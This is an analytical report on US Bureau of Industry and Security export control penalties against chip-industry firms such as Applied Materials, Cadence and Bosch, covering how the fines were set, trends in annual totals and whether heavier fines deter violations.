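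BIS fined Cadence $95,312,000, slightly more than twice the value of the sales and loans. The fine could exceed twice the value because the maximum for a small transaction is a fixed sum instead, and because BIS had brought five other charges. The legal maximum for the 56 sales and loans was between about $91 million and $112 million. Cadence probably paid close to the most the law allowed, unless BIS put a high value on the transfers to Phytium.

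Cadence also pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, as Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Software and Semiconductor Company Resolves Criminal and Civil Export Control Enforcement* recounts. BIS suspended half of its fine until Cadence paid the criminal penalty, then counted that half as paid. Cadence had to pay more than $140.6 million in total, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025). BIS also ordered two audits of Cadence's export compliance, including its supervision of the Chinese subsidiary.

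### Applied Materials: a detour through Korea

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Until September 2020 it built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC. Workers at SMIC's factories then added an outer enclosure and a loading unit from Singapore.

On 25 September 2020, BIS told Applied in writing that it now needed a licence to send this equipment to SMIC, because of the risk of military use. The next day a managing director told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea", according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*.

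Applied had come up with the Korean plan that spring, when it began preparing for restrictions on customers such as SMIC. Staff in Gloucester would partly build the modules for each machine, then ship them to Applied's Korean subsidiary with the parts needed to finish them. The subsidiary would complete and test the modules and send them to SMIC. Applied used this process only for SMIC and kept supplying all its other customers with ion implanting equipment from Gloucester.

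Applied had also sought licences but feared losing the customer while it waited. One manager warned that competitors were "knocking on their door" at SMIC, and the company estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. It shipped equipment for 54 machines from Korea between March 2021 and June 2022. Including two attempted shipments, the equipment was worth $126,250,150.

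#### The "substantial transformation" argument

The EAR cover American goods anywhere in the world but foreign-made goods only in some cases, such as when controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of the product (usually 25 percent) or a foreign direct product rule applies. If the work in Korea turned the modules into a foreign product, Applied would not automatically need a licence.

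Applied Materials' trade staff decided that the modules had undergone "substantial transformation" in Korea, giving great weight to the hours of labour spent there. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block when a shipment met the criteria on their checklist.

Substantial transformation is a legal test from customs law that helps to decide which country a product comes from. BIS pointed out that the concept does not appear in the EAR. Applied had started building the equipment in the United States after receiving an order from SMIC. Nearly all the parts needed to finish it, whether American or foreign, had also gone to Korea from Gloucester, and some of the modules had only been stored in Korea. BIS concluded that assembling and testing the equipment there did not stop it from being American.

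The 25 percent threshold did not help Applied either. It covers foreign products that contain American parts, and BIS found no foreign product here. Labour costs do not count towards the threshold in any case.

BIS's reasoning is convincing on these facts, but BIS limited its conclusion to work abroad that uses "little or no" foreign content sourced outside the United States. A manufacturer that starts building a machine in Ohio and adds a third of the parts from Korean suppliers cannot tell from the order whether the finished machine is American.

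#### The maximum fine for a mistake

BIS fined Applied $252,500,300, exactly twice the value of the goods. BIS (2026) called this its second-highest penalty ever. Applied must also complete two audits of its chipmaking exports to China. If it fails to pay on time or misses an audit, BIS can activate a three-year denial order. This threat is serious because Applied has earned about 90 percent of its revenue abroad. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments have left the company.

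Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations. BIS used the same word in its order and did not charge the company with knowingly breaking the law. BIS can therefore impose the maximum penalty even on companies it does not accuse of knowing their sales were illegal.

### Bosch: four years of wrong advice

Bosch, the German engineering company, makes tiny sensors that detect motion, pressure and direction in phones and cars. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its German subsidiaries sold Huawei about $72.4 million of goods, mostly these sensors but also some automotive software.

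In August 2020, BIS extended a foreign direct product rule so that foreign companies needed a licence to sell Huawei any goods made with certain American technology. The German company Bosch deposited layers of silicon using machines that a supplier outside the United States had made with American technology. Bosch therefore needed an American licence to sell sensors made on those machines to Huawei.

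Bosch's compliance staff misread the Huawei rule within days. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), a German employee told managers on 25 August 2020 that the sensors needed no licence if they contained less than 25 percent American content and no American content of certain controlled types. The employee had confused two tests. The 25 percent threshold concerns American parts inside a foreign product, while the Huawei rule depended on the equipment used to make the product. Other staff wrongly concluded that the rule did not cover software.

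Suppliers and colleagues gave Bosch several chances to correct the mistake:

- In September 2020, a company that assembled and tested its chips warned that selling the results to Huawei might be illegal.
- That same month, an American compliance employee sent a list of questions about production equipment. A senior manager hoped to avoid answering them, writing, "I am looking for every minute I can spare the team."
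- In February 2021, another compliance employee advised that products made on the silicon-layering machines must not go to Huawei. Staff signed the supplier's certificate anyway after the manager showed them the August 2020 email.
- In June 2023, a potential supplier explained the rule and mentioned BIS's $300 million penalty against Seagate for selling to Huawei. A German compliance employee dismissed this as the supplier's "internal policy".

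Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but for most of this period its American export control team was mainly two people, one of whom also worked on customs and tariffs. Bosch's software blocked orders from Huawei, but compliance staff repeatedly released them, relying on the 2020 email. Applied Materials had overridden its own blocks in much the same way.

When Bosch discovered the problem, it stopped the sales, hired outside lawyers and reported itself to BIS and the Justice Department. BIS fined it $36,184,680, half the value of the goods. Assistant Secretary David Peters said that Bosch had "several opportunities to avoid these violations" and that the case also showed the benefits of self-disclosure (BIS, 2026). BIS did not order audits, but it can bar Bosch from exporting for a year if the company does not pay.

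The Department of Justice (2026) decided not to prosecute Bosch, citing its disclosure, cooperation and corrective steps, which included hiring 66 compliance employees. It also considered the BIS fine an adequate penalty. Bosch said its mistakes were not wilful. Prosecutors did not rule on that point but agreed to stop investigating, and they remain free to charge individuals.

As a condition of its agreement with the Department of Justice, Bosch had to give up its pre-tax profit from the sales, $11,430,098. This did not increase its total bill, because the department credited $7,829,069 that Bosch was paying to BIS, and BIS credited the remaining $3,601,029 that Bosch paid under the agreement. Bosch paid $36,184,680 in total, the same as the BIS fine alone and about three times its profit.

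### Ordinary goods for SMIC

Most exporters can sell flowmeters and brushes to most countries without a licence. BIS classifies such goods as EAR99, meaning they are subject to the EAR but not on its list of specifically controlled items. Exporters still need a licence to sell them to SMIC, and several smaller suppliers learned this only after shipping without one.

Exyte, a German company that designs and builds factories, was working on a chip plant for SMIC in Beijing. Its Chinese subsidiary arranged for local suppliers to deliver 884 items worth $2,850,030, nearly all of them flowmeters and pressure transmitters. The subsidiary knew that SMIC would receive the goods but, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, did not realise that American rules could apply to a distributor's deliveries within China.

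Exyte investigated and disclosed the sales, and BIS fined it $1.5 million for causing or aiding 13 violations. The base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious case is usually capped at half the value of the goods, and the fine exceeded that by about $75,000. BIS either rounded up or counted something against the company, perhaps its weak compliance controls. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke read the case as confirming that companies can expect fines even for disclosed violations if these involve major policy concerns such as semiconductors or listed buyers.

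Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian company, makes polyvinyl alcohol brushes for cleaning silicon wafers. Between May 2021 and May 2024 it sold about $400,088 of brushes and related products to two SMIC companies through Chinese distributors. According to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026), Coastal always knew where the brushes were going and sometimes shipped them directly to SMIC. It had no formal export compliance policies. When BIS contacted the company, a senior executive said that Coastal had not known the sales were illegal. Coastal stopped the sales once it learned that it needed a licence.

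BIS charged Coastal with 18 basic violations and imposed a $1.7 million penalty, but suspended all of it, as KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports. The base penalty in a non-egregious case could not have exceeded $400,088, so BIS probably treated the case as egregious, even though it did not accuse Coastal of knowingly breaking the law. Because each sale was small, a fixed maximum applied to each of the 18 violations, for a total legal maximum of at least $6.7 million.

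The suspension lasts a year and depends on Coastal improving its compliance. In Morgan Lewis' *BIS Suspends $1.7m Fine on California Semiconductor Tool Company* (2026), partner Michael Huneke pointed out that BIS has long considered whether companies can afford their fines, but said one year was "not a lot of time". BIS has given at least one other company longer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* describes a case in which BIS suspended a denial order and a fine of the same size for five years. The company had sold listed Chinese buyers equipment for recording animals' brain signals.

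Solventum, a Minnesota company, agreed to pay a $1.6 million penalty over filtration devices worth roughly $1 million, most of which went to a SMIC subsidiary, according to Hoodline's *Feds Nail Maplewood's Solventum With $1.6 Million Fine Over China Sales* (2026).

### Why the fines differ so much

BIS's guidelines explain part of the gap between fines of 3 and 200 percent of the goods' value. For expensive goods, the highest ceiling is twice their value, which is what Applied paid. The lowest is half their value, which is what Bosch paid, so the ceilings account for a fourfold difference. GlobalFoundries paid about one-seventeenth of the lowest ceiling. No formula in the guidelines produces that figure, so most of the gap comes from BIS's discretion.

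#### Disclosure

The clearest difference among the six cases is whether the company reported its own violations. The three that did were fined 3, 50 and 53 percent of the value of their goods, while the other three were fined at least 200 percent. BIS did not mention a self-disclosure in its orders against Cadence and Applied, and their fines were too close to the maximum to include much, if any, discount for one.

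If BIS had treated Bosch's case as egregious and undisclosed, the base penalty could have been at least $145 million, about $109 million more than Bosch paid. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* links the fine, which was half the value of the sales, to the company's disclosure, though BIS did not explain its calculation.

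But disclosure probably does not fully explain the lower penalties. A company that finds a data-entry error has less to fear from reporting it than one whose employees have written emails about a "too sensitive" customer. The companies that disclose may therefore have milder cases, and six settlements are too few to separate the effect of disclosure from that of milder violations.

#### Knowledge

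A company's knowledge of the law is a poor predictor of its fine. Cadence had reason to know that its customer was an alias of a listed university, while Applied had misread the regulations, yet both were fined at least twice the value of their goods. Coastal said it did not know the rule existed, and it received the highest nominal fine relative to the value of its goods. The lawyer Fisher-Owens told Kharon that some recent violations were "the result of ignorance of the law" and that others came from misunderstanding how far the EAR reach.

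The fines fit better with what managers did to keep a restricted customer. Applied set up a separate production route for SMIC after BIS told the company it needed a licence. Cadence stopped selling to one customer and moved its software to a closely linked company. Both decisions involved senior people, which can make a case egregious under the guidelines. Bosch's managers ignored warnings for four years, but they did not build a new supply route for Huawei. That difference matters, but without the disclosure it perhaps would not justify a fourfold gap.

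#### The goods

The type of goods probably affected the penalties in the largest cases. Ion implanters are essential for making chips, and SMIC told Applied that they were the bottleneck in expanding one of its factories. Cadence's tools went to a university that builds military supercomputers. Bosch's sensors were for consumer products and cars, so BIS had less reason to see serious harm to national security.

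This does not explain the smaller cases. Exyte's flowmeters and GlobalFoundries' wafers were both subject to light controls, but Exyte's fine was 18 times as high relative to the value of the goods. Coastal's brushes were hardly more dangerous than the flowmeters. The difference came from their low price, which allowed BIS to use the fixed sum per violation. BIS did the same later in 2026 in the case of Container Manufacturing, the supplier of can-making parts.

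#### A change of policy

The best evidence for a stricter policy comes from the companies that cooperated. GlobalFoundries settled under the Biden administration and paid 3 percent. Under the Trump administration, Exyte and Bosch disclosed their violations and paid 53 and 50 percent. Integra's 49 percent fine in 2026 fits this pattern. Companies that did not disclose were already being fined heavily before Trump returned to office, as Seagate was in 2023 and Haas in January 2025.

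The comparison depends heavily on GlobalFoundries, which may have had an unusually strong case for leniency because BIS had licensed similar shipments. BIS had also just removed the fixed reductions from its penalty guidelines, and later companies may be paying more because of that change rather than new leadership. Still, the licensing alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. At the GlobalFoundries rate, Bosch would have paid about $2.1 million instead of $36.2 million.

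## How much penalties have risen

Export control penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar year 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Administrative penalties rose from $10 million to $108 million, and penalties from criminal cases rose from $6 million to $216 million. Indictments rose far less, from 112 to 162, or 45 percent.

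The criminal figures combine fines, forfeited proceeds of crime, and restitution to victims. Courts impose these penalties, and BIS counts them when its agents worked on the case.

Based on BIS's figures, penalties rose about 20-fold, not 18-fold. An 18-fold rise would require a 2024 total of $18 million, and rounding can't explain the difference. The error slightly understates the increase, but it matters much less than the choice of 2024 as the base year.

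### Yearly totals since 2018

The table uses US government fiscal years, which end on 30 September, except where marked. Most figures come from the annual reports of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), including its *FY 2022 Annual Report* and *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from summaries of BIS's reports in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise* and *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. The civil total for 2019 comes from Export Compliance Daily (2021).

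| Year | Civil penalties | Administrative actions | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1.4 billion (ZTE alone) | – | – | Fewer than 36 |
| 2019 | Nearly $18 million | – | – | 36 |
| 2020 | $32.9 million | 31 | $2.1 million | 36 |
| 2021 | $9.8 million | 57 | $8.3 million | 50 |
| 2022 | $1.9 million | 69 | $10.4 million | 58 |
| 2023 | $303.4 million | 147 | $14.1 million | 67 |
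| 2024 (calendar) | $10 million | – | $6 million | – |
| 2025 | $108.1 million | 53 | $170.8 million | 65 |
| 2025 (calendar) | $108 million | – | $216 million | – |
| 2026, to September | Over $297 million | – | – | – |

Civil penalties have not climbed steadily. They totaled between $2 million and $33 million in five of these years, and in the other four, one or two very large settlements each year pushed them past $100 million.

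The 2024 civil total was far below that of 2023, but about the same as in 2021 and five times as high as in 2022. It was low compared with fiscal 2016, for which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY 2018 CJ* (2024), a budget request to Congress, reports over $23 million in administrative penalties. For criminal penalties, 2024 was the weakest year since 2020.

Criminal enforcement was already growing before Trump returned to office. Convictions rose from 36 in 2020 to 67 in 2023, then fell slightly by 2025. Total prison time imposed rose from about 615 months in 2020 to 1,779 in 2023 and 2,668 in 2025. One defendant received 405 of the months imposed in 2025, but the total would still have clearly increased without him.

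### A few very large cases

In 2023 BIS fined the hard disk drive maker Seagate $300 million. Seagate had kept shipping millions of drives to Huawei after a foreign direct product rule led its two main competitors to stop. The fine made up 99 percent of that year's civil penalties, and the rest totaled $3.4 million.

Seagate's is still the largest "stand-alone" penalty BIS has imposed. Applied Materials' $252 million is the second largest, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told a congressional committee. That category excludes ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that settled with several agencies at once. In March 2017, BIS fined ZTE $661 million, with $300 million suspended, and ZTE also made a plea agreement with prosecutors (Federal Register, 2018). Fifteen months later, ZTE agreed to a further $1.4 billion settlement, the largest in BIS's history (Miller & Chevalier, *Trade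 Compliance Flash Recent Enforcement Actions Key Takeaways ZTE and Ericsson*, 2018). Both settlements came in Trump's first term, so 2026 is not the highest year for penalties under him.

One case can also make up most of a smaller annual total. The $31.4 million fine against Nordic, which BIS upheld in 2020, would account for almost all of that year's civil penalties.

Cadence's $95.3 million fine made up 88 percent of the civil penalty total in fiscal 2025. The other nine fines came to $12.8 million.

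Two cases accounted for about 90 percent of the total value of criminal penalties in fiscal 2025. Cadence's criminal fine was $78.5 million. Hansen Helicopters and a defendant named John Walker owed $75.3 million between them, mostly through a forfeiture. BIS lists their case under "helicopter parts to the Philippines", but the charges were for aircraft fraud, uncertified mechanics and pilots, wire fraud and similar offences. Because none was an export control charge, the case is not evidence that exporters face heavier penalties.

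Without Cadence and the helicopter case, civil and criminal penalties for fiscal 2025 come to about $30 million, less than twice the 2024 total. The 18-fold rise therefore came mostly from those two cases. Excluding them is somewhat unfair to BIS, because a campaign against serious violations ought to produce a few very large fines.

### Money counted twice

Double counting in the Cadence case also inflates the 2025 total. BIS counts both the company's full fine and its criminal penalty, although it credited $47.7 million of one against the other. Counting that amount once reduces the total from $324 million to about $276 million, which is 17 times the 2024 figure.

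The credits that Unicat and Haas received hardly affect BIS's figures, because BIS leaves the Treasury's penalties out of its total.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not always have counted suspended fines the same way. Its two ZTE settlements alone add up to $2.06 billion, but in a presentation with figures up to August 2019, BIS put all its administrative penalties since fiscal 2010 at "nearly $2 billion". It presumably left out some suspended fines then, whereas its 2025 total includes them in full. Comparisons over many years may therefore slightly exaggerate the rise.

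BIS may also have used the wrong dates for its calendar 2025 total. It reports civil penalties of $108,070,105 for fiscal 2025 and $108 million for calendar 2025, although the calendar year starts three months later. The ten fines it lists for the fiscal year add up to exactly the first figure, and four of them, worth $4.4 million, date from November and December 2024. For the calendar figure to be right, BIS must have imposed about $4.3 million in new fines in the last quarter of 2025. Exyte's $1.5 million fine is part of that. Either other settlements supplied the rest, or BIS reused its fiscal-year total and so counted the four fines in both of the years it was comparing. The amount is too small to change the overall result.

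Assistant Secretary David Peters gave a lower figure for fiscal 2025, $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, The Free Press Journal reported. He listed more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution separately, which brings the sum to about $279 million. The calendar-year total of $324 million is about $45 million higher because it includes more from criminal cases.

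### How a threefold and an 18-fold rise can both be right

Kevin Kurland and Kate Koren, writing for CSIS, reached a much lower multiple than BIS did. They counted more than $297 million in BIS fines as of September 2026, more than triple the average for the past five years, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

The yearly totals give a similar result. From 2021 to 2025, civil penalties averaged about $87 million a year, and $297 million is 3.4 times that. The multiple changes enormously with the base:

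| Base | Civil penalties in the base period | $297 million compared with the base |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | About 30 times |
| Average of 2021 to 2025, without Seagate | $27 million | 11 times |
| Average of 2021 to 2025 | $87 million | 3.4 times |
| 2025 | $108 million | 2.7 times |
| 2023 | $303 million | Slightly less |

BIS compared civil and criminal penalties in 2025 with those of a single earlier year, while CSIS compared only BIS's own fines in 2026 with a five-year average. Most of the difference between their results comes from the choice of baseline. If BIS had compared its 2025 figure of $324 million with the 2020 to 2024 average of about $80 million, it would have reported a fourfold rise.

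Both baselines skew the comparison. Using 2024 compares a year that had a very large case with one that had none. CSIS's five-year average of $87 million is a fairer baseline because it includes a large fine on both sides, but Seagate alone accounts for more than two-thirds of it, so it doesn't represent a typical year. BIS imposed far less than the average in three of the five years and far more in one.

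### The typical fine

Annual totals are a poor guide to what a company might pay for a violation. The ten fines in fiscal 2025 averaged $10.8 million, but nine of them were less than half that, and the median was about $1.1 million.

BIS signed five of these orders in the last 11 weeks of the Biden administration and five in the first eight months under Trump:

| Before 20 January 2025 | Fine | After 20 January 2025 | Fine |
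|---|---|---|---|
| Indium | $180,000 | Hallewell | $374,474 |
| Unicat | $391,183 | Luminultra | $685,051 |
| GlobalFoundries | $500,000 | Andritz | $1,577,397 |
| Haas | $1,500,000 | Alpha and Omega | $4,250,000 |
| Integra | $3,300,000 | Cadence | $95,312,000 |

The median fine roughly tripled, from $500,000 in the first group to about $1.6 million in the second. Each group had only five cases, so one or two different companies could have changed that result. The cases also differed in the value of the goods and the seriousness of the violations. Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, for instance, had sent Huawei about 1,650 power controllers and other parts, and BIS charged 11 of its 15 violations as knowing.

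BIS signed its Integra order on 17 December 2024, so the case belongs to 2024, not 2026. This weakens the argument that the Trump administration became stricter with companies that cooperate. The Biden administration fined Integra, which had disclosed its violations, about half the value of the goods involved, much as the Trump administration later fined Andritz, Exyte and Bosch. GlobalFoundries' 3 percent penalty now looks more like an exception than the earlier norm for companies that disclosed.

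Fines did not become more frequent in 2025 either. After fining Haas on 17 January, BIS imposed no fines until Alpha and Omega's on 27 June, though the gap may reflect the time a new administration often needs to fill posts. Of the 53 administrative actions BIS completed in the fiscal year, 29 were denial orders against people with criminal convictions and 13 concerned temporary denial orders, mostly renewals of orders against Russian airlines. The other 11 were settlements, including one with M&M Wireless, which paid no fine.

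The number of warning letters does not suggest a harder line on minor violations either. BIS sent 454 in fiscal 2020, 500 in 2021, 517 in 2022 and 455 in 2025.

### 2026 so far

BIS had already exceeded its 2025 total for civil penalties by February 2026, when it announced the Applied Materials fine. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler later said that administrative penalties had doubled from the previous year (Torres Trade Law, 2026), an increase that the Applied fine alone was enough to produce.

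Applied and Bosch account for about 97 percent of the $297 million that CSIS counted. The year's other fines resemble those of 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026) reports that BIS fined the thermal camera maker in the same month as the Applied announcement, for 19 alleged violations between 2017 and 2024 that the company had disclosed. Container Manufacturing was also fined $1 million, Solventum $1.6 million, and Coastal $1.7 million, though Coastal's entire fine was suspended. The median of all six fines, including Applied's and Bosch's, is $1.65 million.

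That is above the 2025 median, but the six may not represent the whole year. Even if they do, a rise from $1.1 million to $1.65 million is much smaller than the rise in annual totals. The biggest change is in the number of very large fines. BIS imposed three of more than $30 million between July 2025 and June 2026, while the Biden administration imposed one in four years.

### What the totals can show about policy

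BIS imposed about $400 million in civil penalties between Trump's return to office and September 2026. The yearly totals for 2021 to 2024, which leave out the last three months of 2023, add up to roughly $325 million. The current administration has therefore imposed more than its predecessor in less than half the time, even though the earlier total includes Seagate's large penalty. This is the strongest evidence in the totals that penalties have risen, although three companies, Cadence, Applied and Bosch, account for 96 percent of the $400 million.

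Most of these penalties are for conduct that predates the administration. The sales behind the Cadence, Applied and Bosch fines had all ended by September 2024. Kharon described the chip penalties of early 2026 as the outcome of a series of long-running investigations, nearly all of them about SMIC. Container Manufacturing is an exception, since two of its ten shipments left in March 2025. A different administration would have inherited most of the same cases and might have closed some of them around the same time.

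Trump administration officials did decide how to settle these cases. Under the guidelines they inherited, they could have fined Applied much less than the legal maximum, especially as they did not accuse it of knowingly breaking the law. Their decision not to is better evidence of a strict policy than the annual total, which depends on how many large investigations happened to finish that year. The totals don't show how much the Biden administration would have fined Applied, but its treatment of Seagate suggests that it might also have sought a very large fine.

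BIS has imposed large fines even though it appeared "relatively inactive" on export controls for most of the first year and a half of Trump's second term, compared with the previous four years, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The firm cited high staff turnover and a long government shutdown, among other causes.

Indictments are a better guide than fines to what investigators and prosecutors are doing now, because they come much earlier in a case. The 45 percent increase in indictments in 2025 is substantial, and no single company can dominate it as Cadence dominates total fines. However, at least 28 of the 65 convictions in fiscal 2025 involved guns, gun parts or ammunition, many of them bound for Mexico or the Caribbean. If the new indictments follow the same pattern, a large share of the increase comes from cases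 against gun smugglers rather than companies that sell chips or machine tools.

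## The case that heavier fines deter violations

Supporters of heavier fines argue that some companies will break export rules as long as doing so is profitable. At BIS's annual conference in March 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic" increase in enforcement, including larger fines, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler made the argument more fully to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2026. He said in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that before Trump returned to office, penalties were "anemic" and too many businesses viewed export controls as "a cost of doing business". A company that thinks this way budgets for an occasional fine and keeps selling. Kessler said this had "changed dramatically", citing the rise in penalties and the settlements with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch. These examples show that BIS punishes companies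 more heavily, but they are not evidence of deterrence, which would mean that companies now break the rules less often.

Assistant Secretary David Peters had gone further in February, two weeks after BIS announced the Applied fine. He argued in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026) that even the legal maximum is "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared ECRA's fixed limit of about $374,000 with the $1.2 million that the State Department can impose for an unlawful arms export. That difference matters mainly for sales below $600,000, because ECRA's alternative limit is twice the value of the sale, which exceeds $1.2 million for larger sales.

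### An argument from both parties

Officials under President Biden had been making the same case since 2022. That June Matthew Axelrod, who then held Peters's post, announced larger fines, and settlements without a fine for less serious violations. He also stopped letting companies settle without admitting fault, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *BIS increases administrative penalties for export control violators*. In January 2024 Axelrod said BIS was clearing away minor cases to focus on bigger ones, where it would impose penalties high enough to "get everyone's attention".

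Eleven months later, Democratic staff working for Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that no such fines had appeared. Their report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), followed a 15-month inquiry into why American chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. The staff examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. None of the four had a compliance programme that fully met BIS's voluntary recommendations. Between fiscal 2022 and May 2024, BIS reviewed the export control plans of only four semiconductor-related companies, none of which were manufacturers the staff examined.

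The staff concluded that BIS's fines were too small to compel companies to do better. They recommended higher fines, but also wanted BIS to make certain parts of a compliance programme mandatory and require regular outside reviews. BIS defended its voluntary approach, saying it could get new precautions from companies quickly by asking for them. It also feared that the Senate inquiry would make the four manufacturers less willing to cooperate. Heavier fines could have the same effect, though the discount for self-disclosure gives companies some reason to keep talking to BIS.

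BIS also told the subcommittee that it had never based a charge of a knowing violation on a company's awareness of a high probability that it was breaking the rules. The staff wanted BIS to bring such charges against sellers that ignore warning signs. BIS came close to doing so in July 2025, when it charged Cadence with having "reason to know" who its customer was.

The staff's finding that BIS had imposed no significant fines is hard to reconcile with the $300 million fine against Seagate in 2023, though it fits 2024 much better. Kessler's word "anemic" also fits 2023 poorly, since that was a record year for civil penalties, excluding the ZTE case. Still, a Democratic staff report and officials in a Republican administration reached nearly the same conclusion 19 months apart, so demand for heavier fines is unlikely to disappear with a change of president.

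### When a fine outweighs the profit

The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning behind this position in 1968. He argued that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

Suppose a company is considering an unlawful sale. Let m be its profit as a share of the price, p the chance that BIS will fine it, and k the fine as a multiple of the sale. On average the company expects to lose p × k of the sale's value in fines. The sale is therefore tempting if:

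m > p × k

At a profit margin of 30 percent, a fine of twice the sale's value deters the company only if the chance of being fined exceeds 15 percent, because 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. With a fine of four times the value, which Congress is considering as a new maximum, the chance needs to exceed only 7.5 percent.

The table shows how likely a fine must be to cancel out the profit. The last column uses Bosch's actual pre-tax margin on its sales to Huawei, which was 16 percent (about $11.4 million on $72.4 million of sales).

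| Fine as a multiple of the sale | Example | Chance needed at a 30% margin | Chance needed at a 16% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | GlobalFoundries | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0.5 | Bosch, Andritz | 60% | 32% |
| 2 | Applied Materials | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | Proposed maximum | 7.5% | 4% |
| 51 | Haas | 0.6% | 0.3% |

GlobalFoundries, which was fined 3 percent, had made an error and reported it. A fine that small could not deter a profitable sale even if BIS caught every violation. But a company that plans to break the rules does not plan to report itself, so it should expect a fine closer to Applied's or Haas's if BIS finds out.

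Deterring smugglers may take a stronger threat than deterring ordinary exporters, because smugglers can charge more. A trader who resells a server for twice what it cost keeps half the sale price as profit. A fine of twice the sale price would deter that trader only if the chance of paying it were above 25 percent.

### Delay, repeated sales and honest mistakes

The formula treats the fine as immediate, but BIS usually takes years to impose one. Applied shipped its equipment to SMIC in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026. If a company discounts future money by 10 percent a year, a fine five years away counts only 62 percent as much as the same fine today. At a 30 percent margin, the chance of a fine worth twice the transaction must then exceed 24 percent, rather than 15 percent, to deter the sale.

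A company that refuses a sale can also lose more than the profit on that sale. Applied estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year, four times its eventual fine. BIS did not accuse Applied of weighing that loss against a possible fine, but another company in its position might accept a heavy fine on a few shipments to keep the customer.

The formula also omits factors that make the threat stronger. A company under investigation pays lawyers and may face audits, a denial order or criminal charges. Repeated sales also raise the risk. If BIS has a 5 percent chance of noticing any one sale, independently of the others, it has about a 40 percent chance of noticing at least one of ten. Investigators who find one can search the company's records for the rest, and the fine may cover all of them.

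The formula's biggest gap concerns companies that do not know they are breaking the law. Exyte and Integra did not realise that they needed a licence, so they did not weigh profits against fines. Fines can influence such companies only by persuading them to spend more on checking whether they need a licence.

A company that makes $1 million of unlawful sales a year by mistake, with a 10 percent chance of being fined twice that amount, faces expected fines of $200,000 a year. Compliance staff who would prevent the mistakes are worth hiring if they cost less than that. A fine of four times the sales would justify spending up to $400,000. Bosch had reason to hire some of its 66 new compliance employees much earlier. But a company has to suspect a problem before it can make this calculation, and it cannot learn from heavier fines alone which rules it is breaking.

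### The chance of being caught

The formula multiplies the chance of a fine by its size, so doubling either has the same effect. Peters acknowledged that the chance matters when he told Congress that violators "exploit our limited numbers". A company is fined only if BIS finds the violation and then chooses to impose a fine. BIS issues far more warning letters than fines, and a company that expects a letter has little to fear from a higher maximum fine.

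The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies heavily on end-use checks. It says it completed 1,840 in fiscal 2025, and that officers stationed at American embassies and consulates conducted 88 percent of them. In 2024 BIS officials told Senate staff that about a quarter of checks usually found a violation or false information, or could not confirm what had happened to the goods. At that rate, about 460 of the fiscal 2025 checks would have raised concerns.

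A bad result does not usually lead straight to a fine, because the buyer is abroad. BIS can add the buyer to a watch list or the Entity List, and it sends agents to ask the American exporter what it knew. If the exporter was deceived, BIS may only warn it to be more careful.

Coverage was thin when the Senate subcommittee investigated. In June 2024 BIS had 11 export control officers in nine countries. For countries outside those officers' areas, it relied on travelling teams, which could make 25 to 30 checks in a week but visited a given country only every two or three years. The four chipmakers' combined exports to Armenia, a known route for goods bound for Russia, were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021. BIS made five checks there related to Russian diversion in fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined. It made none in neighbouring Georgia, where the companies' exports had also risen.

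Outdated computer systems also hampered investigators. Senate staff who inspected BIS's systems in August 2024 found a licensing database, built on technology from 2006, that let users search for only one company at a time. Some fields needed an exact match, so typing "Inc." instead of "Incorporated" could hide a company that was already in the records. Until BIS modernises its technology, which it estimated would cost about $100 million, a smuggler can gain a good deal by using a new company name.

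### Budgets and staff

The administration has asked Congress for much more enforcement money than it has received. For fiscal 2026 it sought $303 million for BIS, as Axios reported in *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Congress provided $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary*. Funding therefore rose 23 percent from the year before, about two-fifths of the increase the administration wanted.

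| Fiscal year | BIS: sought | BIS: granted | Enforcement: sought | Enforcement: granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | $191 million | – | $87 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $235 million | About $194 million | $122 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | Undecided | $301 million | Undecided |

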